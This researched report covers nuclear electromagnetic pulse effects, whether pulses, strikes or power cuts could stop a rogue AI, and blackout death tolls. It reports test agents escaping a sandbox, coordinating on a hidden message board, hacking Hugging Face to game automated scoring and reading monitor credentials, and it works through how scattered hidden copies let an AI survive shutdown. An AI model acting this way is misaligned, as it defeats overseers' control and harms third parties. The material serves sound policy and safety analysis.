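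Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union obtained the measurements it would now want. The pulse from the American tests was so much stronger than physicists had expected that some instruments went off the scale. Physicists developed the correct theory of E1 only after the two countries had agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere and in space. Researchers later corrected the surviving American recordings for distortions from the instruments and the aircraft that carried them, and the corrected recordings agreed well with the theory. Researchers are therefore much more confident in calculations of the field than in any forecast of what it would break.

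### Satellites

Starfish Prime also damaged satellites, mostly through radiation, a separate effect from the pulse that reached the ground. The explosion released vast numbers of fast electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped many of them in a belt around the planet. Satellites passed through this belt on every orbit, and the electrons gradually ruined their solar cells and electronics.

At least six satellites failed in the following months. They included Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, which had been in orbit since April, and Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test. Telstar began to fail in November, after Soviet tests had added more radiation. The United States quickly built another satellite, STARAD, to measure the new belt. Its measurements showed that the belt was fading much more slowly than scientists had expected, and some of the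 electrons remained for years.

A few dozen working satellites were in orbit in 1962. There are now more than ten thousand, most in low orbits, and many use commercial electronics with limited protection against radiation. They carry internet traffic, weather observations and images that relief agencies use after disasters. A government could not confine the radiation to an enemy's satellites or to one side of the planet, so satellites belonging to neutral countries and to the attacker would pass through the same radiation belt. Satellites would keep failing for weeks or months, while damage on the ground made satellite communications more valuable.

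### The Quebec blackout of 1989

Solar storms can produce an effect similar to E3. When a cloud of charged particles from the Sun hits the Earth, the planet's magnetic field shifts, and these changes drive currents through long power lines. On 13 March 1989 a solar storm struck Quebec, where long lines carry power south from distant hydroelectric dams. Much of the province sits on hard rock that conducts electricity poorly, so more of the current flows through the grid.

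Transformers began to distort the current, which made protective controls switch off equipment that kept the voltage steady. Without it, the grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. Six million people lost power, most of them for around nine hours. Most of the equipment on Quebec's grid survived, so the blackout lasted hours instead of months. The storm also badly damaged a large transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey.

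The ground field in Quebec during the 1989 storm is estimated at about two volts per kilometre, less than a tenth of the value used in most E3 studies. A nuclear pulse could therefore collapse a similar grid at least as easily. But the storm lasted many hours, while E3 lasts minutes, and a large transformer takes time to overheat. A sudden blackout is therefore more likely than the destruction of most transformers, although some could fail if they were old or already running hot.

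The Edison Electric Institute, which represents American power companies, warns in *Grid Security Protecting Against EMPs and GMDs* (2019) that confusing the two events could interfere with protection already in place. A solar storm has no E1, so after the Quebec blackout engineers could use working computers, telephones and control systems to restart the grid. After a nuclear explosion, they might have to repair some of these first.

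### How much would fail, and for how long

Three American assessments have shaped the debate. Congress set up the EMP Commission, which published an executive report in 2004 and a longer one on civilian infrastructure in 2008. The commission combined expert judgement and classified information with modelling and equipment tests. It concluded that a pulse could shut down the grid over a large part of the country and that recovery could take months or longer. It worried that many systems would fail together and that each would need the others to recover. For example, power stations need fuel and telephones, but fuel pumps and telephones need power.

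The commission did not claim that every machine would fail. It described tests on 37 cars in which three engines stopped at high field strengths and could be restarted. Savage and colleagues also doubt that more than a small fraction of vehicles would stop. They reject both the idea that civilisation would return to the Stone Age and the idea that nothing much would happen.

Their 2010 report is the second assessment. Metatech had done much of the commission's modelling and testing, so the report does not independently confirm the commission's view. It concentrates on equipment, and its main concerns are control electronics at substations, power stations and control centres, and insulators and small transformers on local lines. Radasky later wrote in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (2014) that an explosion over any continent could cause the "functional collapse" of the grids exposed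 to it.

The third came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose members account for about 90% of American electricity, according to its Senate testimony. EPRI (2019) took three years and combined laboratory tests with scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory and models of the transmission grid. In its main scenario, with an E1 peak of 25,000 volts per metre, roughly 5% of transmission-line ends might have a damaged or disrupted relay. When the analysis was repeated at 50,000 volts per metre, the share that might be affected rose to about 15%.

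Power Magazine reported that EPRI considered a regional voltage collapse possible but found no support for a national blackout lasting many months or years. An earlier EPRI study of E3, published in 2017, found that only three to 14 large transformers were at risk of overheating, depending on the scenario.

| Assessment | Method | Expected failures | Expected duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMP Commission, 2004 and 2008 | Expert judgement, classified information, modelling and equipment tests | Grid collapse over a large area, with damage to many connected systems | Possibly months or longer |
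| Savage and colleagues, 2010 | Physics, calculated voltages and laboratory tests | Some unprotected electronics on long cables, insulators and small transformers | Mainly a study of equipment |
| EPRI, 2019 | Los Alamos scenarios, laboratory tests and a model of the transmission grid | Relays at 5% to 15% of line ends, and possible regional collapse | Similar to past large blackouts if other systems needed for repair still work |

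Much of the disagreement comes from the assumed strength of the pulse. *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid* (Lee and Overbye, 2018) notes that earlier grid studies used E3 peaks of 24 or 40 volts per kilometre. The EMP Commission recommended 85 in 2017, based on Soviet measurements, while EPRI used 35 in 2019. The current in a given line is proportional to the field, so the commission's value implies 2.4 times as much current as EPRI's, enough to put more transformers at risk.

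The effects also depend on the number of explosions. EPRI assumed a single one, according to EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*. Older studies summarised by Savage and colleagues also reached different conclusions for different attacks. Oak Ridge researchers working between 1983 and 1992 expected E1 to cause some local outages, whereas a 1993 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that several pulses could cause major outages.

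EPRI also examined only part of the system. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* lists power stations, local distribution, renewable energy, gas, water and telecommunications among the subjects needing further research. Horton, who led the work, told EPRI Journal that he did not want people to think EPRI had solved the problem, because a pulse "would hit everything". The study is probably the best public evidence about the transmission grid, but it cannot show that the whole country would recover quickly.

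The length of a blackout depends on how fast crews can replace relays as well as how many are damaged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region has 1,000 line ends and a pulse damages the relays at 5% of them. Crews who can replace ten a day would finish in five days, or in 15 days if the pulse damaged 15%. If they lacked fuel, telephones and spare parts and could replace only one a day, the same 15% would take 150 days. Nobody has tested repair rates under such conditions, so EPRI and the commission could agree on the number of broken relays and still disagree about whether the outage would last weeks or months.

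Institutional interests may also play some part. EPRI depends on power companies, which would have to pay for protection if regulators required it. Consultants who specialise in electromagnetic threats get more work if governments take the danger seriously. These interests don't make the calculations wrong, but they are a good reason to want tests by people with less at stake.

### Criticism of the 2019 study and later official work

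The strongest institutional criticism of EPRI came from the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group organised through the US Air Force's Air University. The group was already pessimistic. In *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report*, Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2018) wrote that most experts expected a grid disabled by a pulse or a solar storm to stay down for weeks to months. The report followed a three-day meeting at which more than 135 people held seminars and war games but did not test equipment, so it is better evidence of what they believed than of what a pulse would do.

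Stuckenberg and colleagues were especially worried about nuclear power stations, which need electricity to cool their reactors and spent fuel after shutting down. They warned that some would have about 16 hours of battery power if outside help did not arrive. Batteries are the last resort after the grid and the emergency diesel generators, so the danger depends on whether the generators work and get fuel. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the generators and left operators unable to cool the reactors.

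At a second meeting in spring 2019, nearly 200 people began to review EPRI's work, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) praised the effort but warned that policymakers who relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions would not put effective protection in place. This concern is reasonable, especially since EPRI's scenario was milder than the commission's and left out most of the civilian systems that a grid needs. But the warning does not show that the transmission system would fail for months, and it cannot replace a better estimate.

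Government work has since concentrated on setting shared assumptions and on protection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, formed a task force, whose *EMP Task Force Strategic Recommendations Report* (2019) drew on the EPRI study and a March 2019 presidential order on resilience to electromagnetic pulses. In January 2021 the Department of Energy published benchmark waveforms so that laboratories and power companies could test equipment and model the grid under the same conditions. The Department of Homeland Security published guidance on shielding in 2022.

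Researchers are also studying how grid operators could limit E3's effects with the equipment they already have. In *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies*, Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to do this through the software that operators use to manage the grid. If such measures work, they could reduce the risk of collapse without new transformers, but they would not repair electronics that E1 had already damaged.

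Vermeer concluded in 2025 that the effects of a pulse on real infrastructure probably cannot be known without setting one off. That uncertainty is a serious weakness in any plan to use a pulse against an AI.

### Non-nuclear pulses and microwaves

Pulse generators and microwave weapons can damage electronics without a nuclear explosion. Interference Technology, a trade magazine, reports that the fields in such attacks typically exceed 10,000 volts per metre at the equipment. The attacker has to be close, because the field from a compact source is inversely proportional to distance. A device that produced 10,000 volts per metre at ten metres would produce 1,000 at a hundred metres and 100 at a kilometre, and any walls in between would weaken the field further.

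Savage and colleagues compare E1 with the signal from a 10-kilowatt FM radio station. One mile from the station, its field is about 0.68 volts per metre, so the peak of E1 is 73,500 times stronger. Power rises with the square of the field, so with the same aerial the station would need 5.4 billion times its normal power, or 54 terawatts, to match E1 at that distance. That is about 15 times the world's average electricity output, though the station would need it for only billionths of a second. An aerial with a narrow beam would need less power but expose a smaller area.

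A nuclear explosion avoids this limit because it turns a layer of air hundreds of kilometres wide into the transmitter. Non-nuclear devices have no such transmitter and do not disturb the Earth's magnetic field enough to produce E3. They might disable the electronics in one building, but an attacker would have to bring a device near every target. Vermeer left microwave attacks out of his assessment of global measures against a rogue AI because they would be so hard to scale up.

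## Whether a pulse or strikes could stop an AI that has spread

To stop an AI that has copied itself to servers in many countries, an attacker would have to reach every copy or cut the power to all of them. In his RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer asked whether the United States could do this. His scenario, which no known AI fits, was a rogue AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and that posed a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. It could keep itself running without human maintenance and had gained influence over physical machinery as well as computers.

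Vermeer looked only at measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice: nuclear pulses, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs that would fight the rogue one. He left out strikes on power and computing infrastructure because he thought they would be too hard to scale up worldwide. A large air force could perhaps hit the 99 big AI sites that Epoch AI had listed by late November 2026. But one copy of an AI may need only a few dozen chips, and many universities, banks and ordinary companies have that many.

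### When a pulse would make sense

Vermeer concluded that a pulse would be a reasonable choice only if four conditions held:

1. The pulse damages or disrupts enough of the electronics that the AI needs.
2. The attacker has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
3. The pulse harms the AI more than it harms people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

He thought it might be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack had to cover the whole world.

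Vermeer's analysis relies on E1, the fast phase of the pulse. Large data centres may shield their electronics fairly well against it, but the grid is probably easier to disrupt. Vermeer treats damage to the grid mainly as a side effect, but suggests that later research could consider it as a way to cut off the AI's electricity. Such an attack would cause a blackout for everyone, and data centres with working generators would be among the last places to lose power.

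The number of weapons depends on how much land needs a strong field. One explosion can expose more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half of the peak field. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If the attacker had to cover a tenth of it, the calculation would be:

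150,000,000 km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

By the same method, the contiguous United States alone would need 50 to 100 explosions. The attacker would also have to space them out, because each one disturbs the layer of air that produces the pulse, and that layer needs time to recover. Vermeer does not know how long this would take. The AI and other governments could react in the meantime.

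Vermeer presents the figure of 150 explosions as an extreme example. The number needed is proportional to the area, so covering 1% of the land would take 15 and covering all of it would take 1,500. Fewer would be needed if a weaker field did enough damage. But the areas of strong field would have to overlap to avoid leaving gaps. Even if they were perfect circles, covering a large region would take about 21% more of them, which raises 150 to 181. The United States has several thousand warheads, which would be enough if they were all suitable for this use, but many may not be.

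Even a technically successful pulse could leave people worse off. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack would cripple the computers, telephones and power that people needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

These conditions are hard to satisfy all at once. If the AI's location is unknown, an attack needs many weapons to reach it, and each additional explosion hurts more people and makes retaliation more likely. A few explosions might be enough if the attacker knew where the AI was running, but then there would be better ways to stop it.

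Vermeer's other two options also have serious problems. He found that the United States, acting alone, would probably struggle to shut down the internet, and that even a successful shutdown would disrupt essential services and contain the AI without eradicating it. He thinks specialised AI programs are more likely to work, though still speculative. One kind would use up the computing capacity that the rogue AI needed, and another would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. A program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Its main advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to take over whatever computers it could find. A pulse that destroyed those data centres would remove this advantage.

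### Cutting the power to known sites

Vermeer suggests that if authorities know where the AI is running, they might cut the power to a cluster of data centres or a region. This would do less harm than a pulse and be much less likely to provoke a nuclear response, and engineers could turn the power back on.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could lawfully cut an AI's electricity at short notice. They think a shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identified hardware. If its operator refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Officials might also have trouble finding the right machines, and backup power has kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

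A government could solve some of these problems in advance, for example by passing a law specifying who may order a shutdown and how. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should make the decision and neglect how anyone would carry it out. The operator's cooperation is probably more useful than control of the grid, because the operator knows which machines to stop and can also turn off the generators.

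Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes measures that become harsher as the danger grows. Authorities would start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. They could then divide or shut down networks and deny the AI computing capacity. His most severe measures include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and are for cases in which governments would accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something even worse. His ranking broadly agrees with Vermeer's, but the two are not fully independent because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

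### Why copies survive

A developer's backups at other sites would survive a strike, and an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to make its own copies. A disconnected drive in a cupboard needs no electricity and has no long cable to pick up the pulse, so it would probably survive as long as nobody found it.

Suppose an AI has *n* copies and an attack destroys each one with probability *q*. If these outcomes are independent, the probability of destroying them all is *q*ⁿ.

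| Number of copies | Chance of destroying all if each has a 90% chance of destruction | Chance of destroying all if each has a 99% chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% |

In reality, copies in the same region would often be destroyed together, so the attacker's chances would be somewhat better than this. They would still be poor against an AI that had deliberately scattered its copies. Even an attack with a 99% chance of destroying each of 1,000 copies would leave ten on average.

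Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the problem worse. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them without the developer's permission, and a government cannot recall the downloaded files. According to an Axios report, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), some American proposals for a compulsory "kill switch" on advanced AI have support from both parties, but experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. Axios also reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can counter the harmful use of models already in circulation.

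European officials ran into this difficulty in exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The ministers had some leverage over the model's developer, but lost it when the organisers introduced a competitor's open-weight model that was just as capable and had few safeguards. Bombing the competitor's offices would not have restored that leverage, because other people already had copies of the model.

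### What a copy needs in order to run

Stored weights do nothing until somebody, or another copy of the AI, loads them onto suitable chips. An older chip such as the Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 such chips. Together they use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, which a fairly ordinary backup generator can supply. Engineers can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, so that seven chips can hold them.

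If an attack destroyed 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted, about 200,000 would remain, enough to run about 8,000 copies of the uncompressed model. That is close to the 10,000 copies that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine doing AI research. The comparison assumes the AI could find the surviving chips, take control of them and keep them powered, but it shows how much an attacker would have to destroy.

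Such an attack would still greatly weaken the AI. By the same arithmetic, the original chips could have run about 800,000 copies. With so few chips left, the AI would probably find it much harder to train a successor, and it could not replace broken chips without factories. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to function on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production and electric power. It could survive in one place with only some of them. Strikes might therefore give people more time to search for the remaining copies, even if they could not destroy them all.

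Authorities would have to find the hidden copies of the AI before life could return to normal. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from acting, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If authorities restore power and networks after containment alone, a dormant copy can start again. After a regional blackout, however, investigators would need electricity and computers to search for those copies. Authorities could not solve this by leaving the power off, because a copy can remain on a disk for years and the population would need electricity much sooner.

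### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

All these options depend on somebody recognising that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which RAND tested how people might handle that uncertainty. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising an imaginary president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

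RAND first told the players that a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

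The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the best response a week later.

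Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a way to communicate if the AI had compromised ordinary networks.

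The players' ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They were brainstorming, so the suggestion is not evidence that a pulse would work. Vermeer, who was also one of the exercise's organisers, was sceptical of the idea in a more detailed paper a few weeks later. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread so far. That spread was written into the scenario, so their pessimism is little evidence of how likely it is.

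In all four exercises, the players wanted a channel to China for discussing rogue AI before a crisis. China's government seems to take AI emergencies seriously too. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and developers had no common way to analyse a loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. It warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. It recommended agreed criteria for detection, regular drills at AI companies and containment measures that staff could use quickly. It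 also asked governments to consider making companies report incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

A year after that report, OpenAI missed several warnings about its own agents. It was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents, instances of these models that could take actions on a computer, were not supposed to have internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

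METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, found about 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. They fit RAND's definition of a rogue AI because they acted outside human control in ways nobody had intended, but they were not trying to harm humanity.

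The following dates come from Forlini, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and from OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
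| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the affected service and resumes testing, and the agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which AI model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop test runs and discover that its agents were responsible |
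| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

OpenAI confirmed its role almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that its investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

The week between the attack and its attribution would have been very dangerous if the AI had been more ambitious. A single ten-gigabit connection can send about 380 copies of a two-terabyte model in seven days. OpenAI did not report that the agents copied any model's weights out of the company, so it could contain the model by stopping its test runs and quarantining the weights. A government that wanted to bomb the responsible data centre on 16 July would not have known which one to hit. The players in RAND's exercise were right to worry about attribution, although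 in this case the developer could eventually identify the source.

The events of early July also illustrate Gruetzemacher's warning about relaxing containment too soon. OpenAI's security team fixed the problems it could see and wiped the message board when it rebuilt the service. The people in charge did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, so they restarted the tests without fixing the underlying problem, and within days the agents were cooperating again.

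Hugging Face responded much faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the break-in. The company closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which it said would usually take days. Commercial AI services had refused to process the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. A general ban on open-weight models, or a pulse that disabled the company's computers, would have taken away the tool that helped it most.

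Hugging Face's engineers could see OpenAI's agents and controlled the machines the agents had broken into, so stopping them was much easier than stopping copies hidden around the world would be. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited as a significant loss of control in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Axios reported that they had also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to hide might have used such access to interfere with the people looking for it.

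Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures in the following weeks, in which their models had hacked real systems during tests. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. These cases make it more believable that an AI could get out of a test environment, but they do not show that it could survive for long without a company's chips and electricity.

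OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system after studying this attack. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants to make shutdowns automatic eventually, which would help because 30 minutes can be long enough to copy a large model's weights to another site.

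## Deaths and hospital failures measured in past blackouts

An attack on a power station, an order to cut power to a region and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would all cut off electricity to people uninvolved in AI. Earlier blackouts are the best guide to how many of them would die. The hospitals whose computers failed in July 2024 still had light, running water and working ventilators, but in a blackout a hospital needs its own source of electricity, as does any patient who depends on a medical device at home.

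### Why official death counts are too low

Doctors rarely record a blackout on a death certificate. If a woman with a weak heart dies after climbing twelve floors because the lift has stopped, her doctor will probably give heart disease as the cause. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect in the same place and period without the blackout. They fit a statistical model to deaths in several earlier years, allowing for factors such as the season and long-term trends, and subtract its prediction from the actual number of deaths.

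In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas disabled gas supplies and power stations, and the grid operator cut off power to millions of people, many of them for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths, including only those in which a medical certifier verified that the storm had played a part (Texas DSHS, 2021). Early counts were lower. *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States* (Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues, 2023) found only 91 Texan deaths in news reports and similar sources up to 2 March.

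BuzzFeed News (2021) used weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019 to predict how many people would have died without the storm, then removed deaths from COVID-19. It estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February alone, with a range from 426 to 978. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week, and few of them would have looked like storm deaths to a coroner. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who reviewed the analysis, later put the toll at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022).

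Karlinsky attributes most of these deaths to the blackout, because neighbouring states had bad weather without a similar rise in deaths. This is fairly good evidence, although the cold may not have been equally severe everywhere. The health department replied that its figure was a count and that his was a statistical exercise. That is true, but the department's count leaves out most of the heart attacks, so it is a poor measure of the total.

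### New York, Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 14 August 2003 reached New York City at about 4:10 on a hot afternoon. Power returned to some districts by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the number predicted by a model based on data from 1987 to 2005 that adjusted for weather, day of the week, season and long-term trends.

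Anderson and Bell estimated about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%). The interval is wide because a city has few fatal accidents in two days. Other deaths rose by 25% (12% to 41%). Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. If the blackout had only killed people who would have died within days anyway, deaths would have dropped below normal after it.

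On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours in mild weather. Its effect on mortality was small enough that researchers had trouble detecting it. Spain's monitoring system predicted 3,483 deaths over the three days starting on the 28th. Chance alone makes such a count vary by roughly its square root, here 59, so even with a perfect prediction the count could easily be 116 higher or lower. With that much variation, 50 deaths caused by the blackout would not be detectable in the total.

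García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more. The excess was higher in 11 of 161 other three-day periods from the same weeks of spring in six different years, so an excess of this size is not very unusual even without a blackout.

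A year later Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, found stronger evidence with a model that also accounted for temperature, public holidays and differences between regions. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a range of 28 to 300, while officials had confirmed seven. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the excess. It was no longer clear over the whole week, possibly because the blackout shortened some very frail people's lives by only a few days. They found no clear excess in Portugal, even though it also lost power.

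The Spanish blackout also interrupted the electronic reporting of deaths for several days. A government that had just attacked a power grid, or suffered such an attack, might therefore have to decide what to do next without reliable death figures.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its power grid. The government attributed 64 deaths to the storm. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* explains that many doctors did not know how to certify deaths that a disaster had caused indirectly. The deaths they missed included those of patients who could not get medicines or operations.

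Two much higher estimates followed in 2018. The first, *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, by Kishore and Marqués, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about who had died and compared the resulting death rate with the official one for the same months of 2016. It estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017 (95% confidence interval 793 to 8,498). Respondents blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. By the end of the year, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity and 64 without water.

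The interval is so wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Hurricane Maria death toll in Puerto Rico could exceed 4,000*. A count of 38 can vary by about 12 either way through chance, so the annual death rate could be anywhere from 9.8 to 18.9 per 1,000 people, with a best estimate of 14.3. The normal rate was about 8.8, so the excess could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per 1,000. One more death in the sample would have added about 320 deaths to the estimate for the island.

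The households surveyed may also have misreported deaths. Kane, in *Detailed Discussion*, pointed out that they reported only 18 deaths in the nearly nine months before the hurricane, although official death rates imply about 57. The survey's estimate would be too low if families also left out later deaths, or too high if they misremembered some earlier deaths as happening after the hurricane. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left to interview.

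The Puerto Rican government commissioned the other estimate from George Washington University. Its researchers used registered deaths for the whole island instead of a sample, and counted them through the end of February 2018. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290, according to a summary in Latino Rebels. They adjusted for emigration, which had reduced the population by 8% in five months. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so ignoring emigration would have made the expected number of deaths too high and the excess too low. The researchers calculated that the estimate would then have been only 1,191.

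The two estimates are consistent, because 2,975 is well inside the survey's interval. The university's figure is more reliable for the total, but the survey gives more information about living conditions and access to care. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* reports that a later review of all the estimates put the total at 3,000 to 3,500. The risk of death stayed high longest in the poorest areas, according to George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018).

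| Blackout | Time without power | Official count | Estimated excess deaths | Excess per million residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 7 | 167 | 3 |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to about a day | – | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 246 | 702 | 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months | 64 | 2,975 | 890 |

The figures in the last column rise steeply with the length of the outage, but duration only partly explains the increase. The Spanish blackout came on a mild spring day, while the Texan one came in severe cold. Many of the people who died in Texas would have survived a power cut of the same length in April. The Puerto Rican figure includes everyone killed by floods, landslides and blocked roads. Not every outage produces a measurable rise in deaths. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on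 deaths in the Tokyo area.

### Hospitals and their generators

Most hospitals have diesel generators that start within seconds, though these often supply only the most important parts of the building. A diesel generator produces about 3.7 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so a hospital that needs one megawatt burns about 270 litres an hour, or 6,500 a day. A 20,000-litre tank would last about three days. After that, the hospital needs a working telephone to order more fuel, a supplier who can pump it without mains power, and a driver who can reach the hospital.

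Generators can also fail long before the fuel runs out. When Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in October 2012, the NYU Langone medical centre lost its backup power, and staff evacuated about 300 patients, carrying many of them down dark staircases. Ambulances could take them to nearby hospitals because those still had electricity.

During Spain's ten-hour blackout in 2025, generators kept scanners and medical records working in many hospitals. But Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, found that many hospitals and ambulance bases lacked stable generators or good access to fuel. None of the country's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. Most petrol stations could not pump fuel, so the services had to monitor each ambulance's fuel and stopped non-urgent transport. Traffic lights also failed, which caused minor accidents and slowed the ambulances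 still running. The blackout was too short to test how long most of these arrangements would last.

### Patients and equipment at home

In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electrical medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods the share is close to 17%, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. These patients have much less backup than a hospital. An oxygen concentrator, which extracts oxygen from the air, typically stops as soon as the mains fail, though portable models have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to Castro-Delgado and colleagues. Patients usually also have a spare oxygen cylinder, but its size varies.

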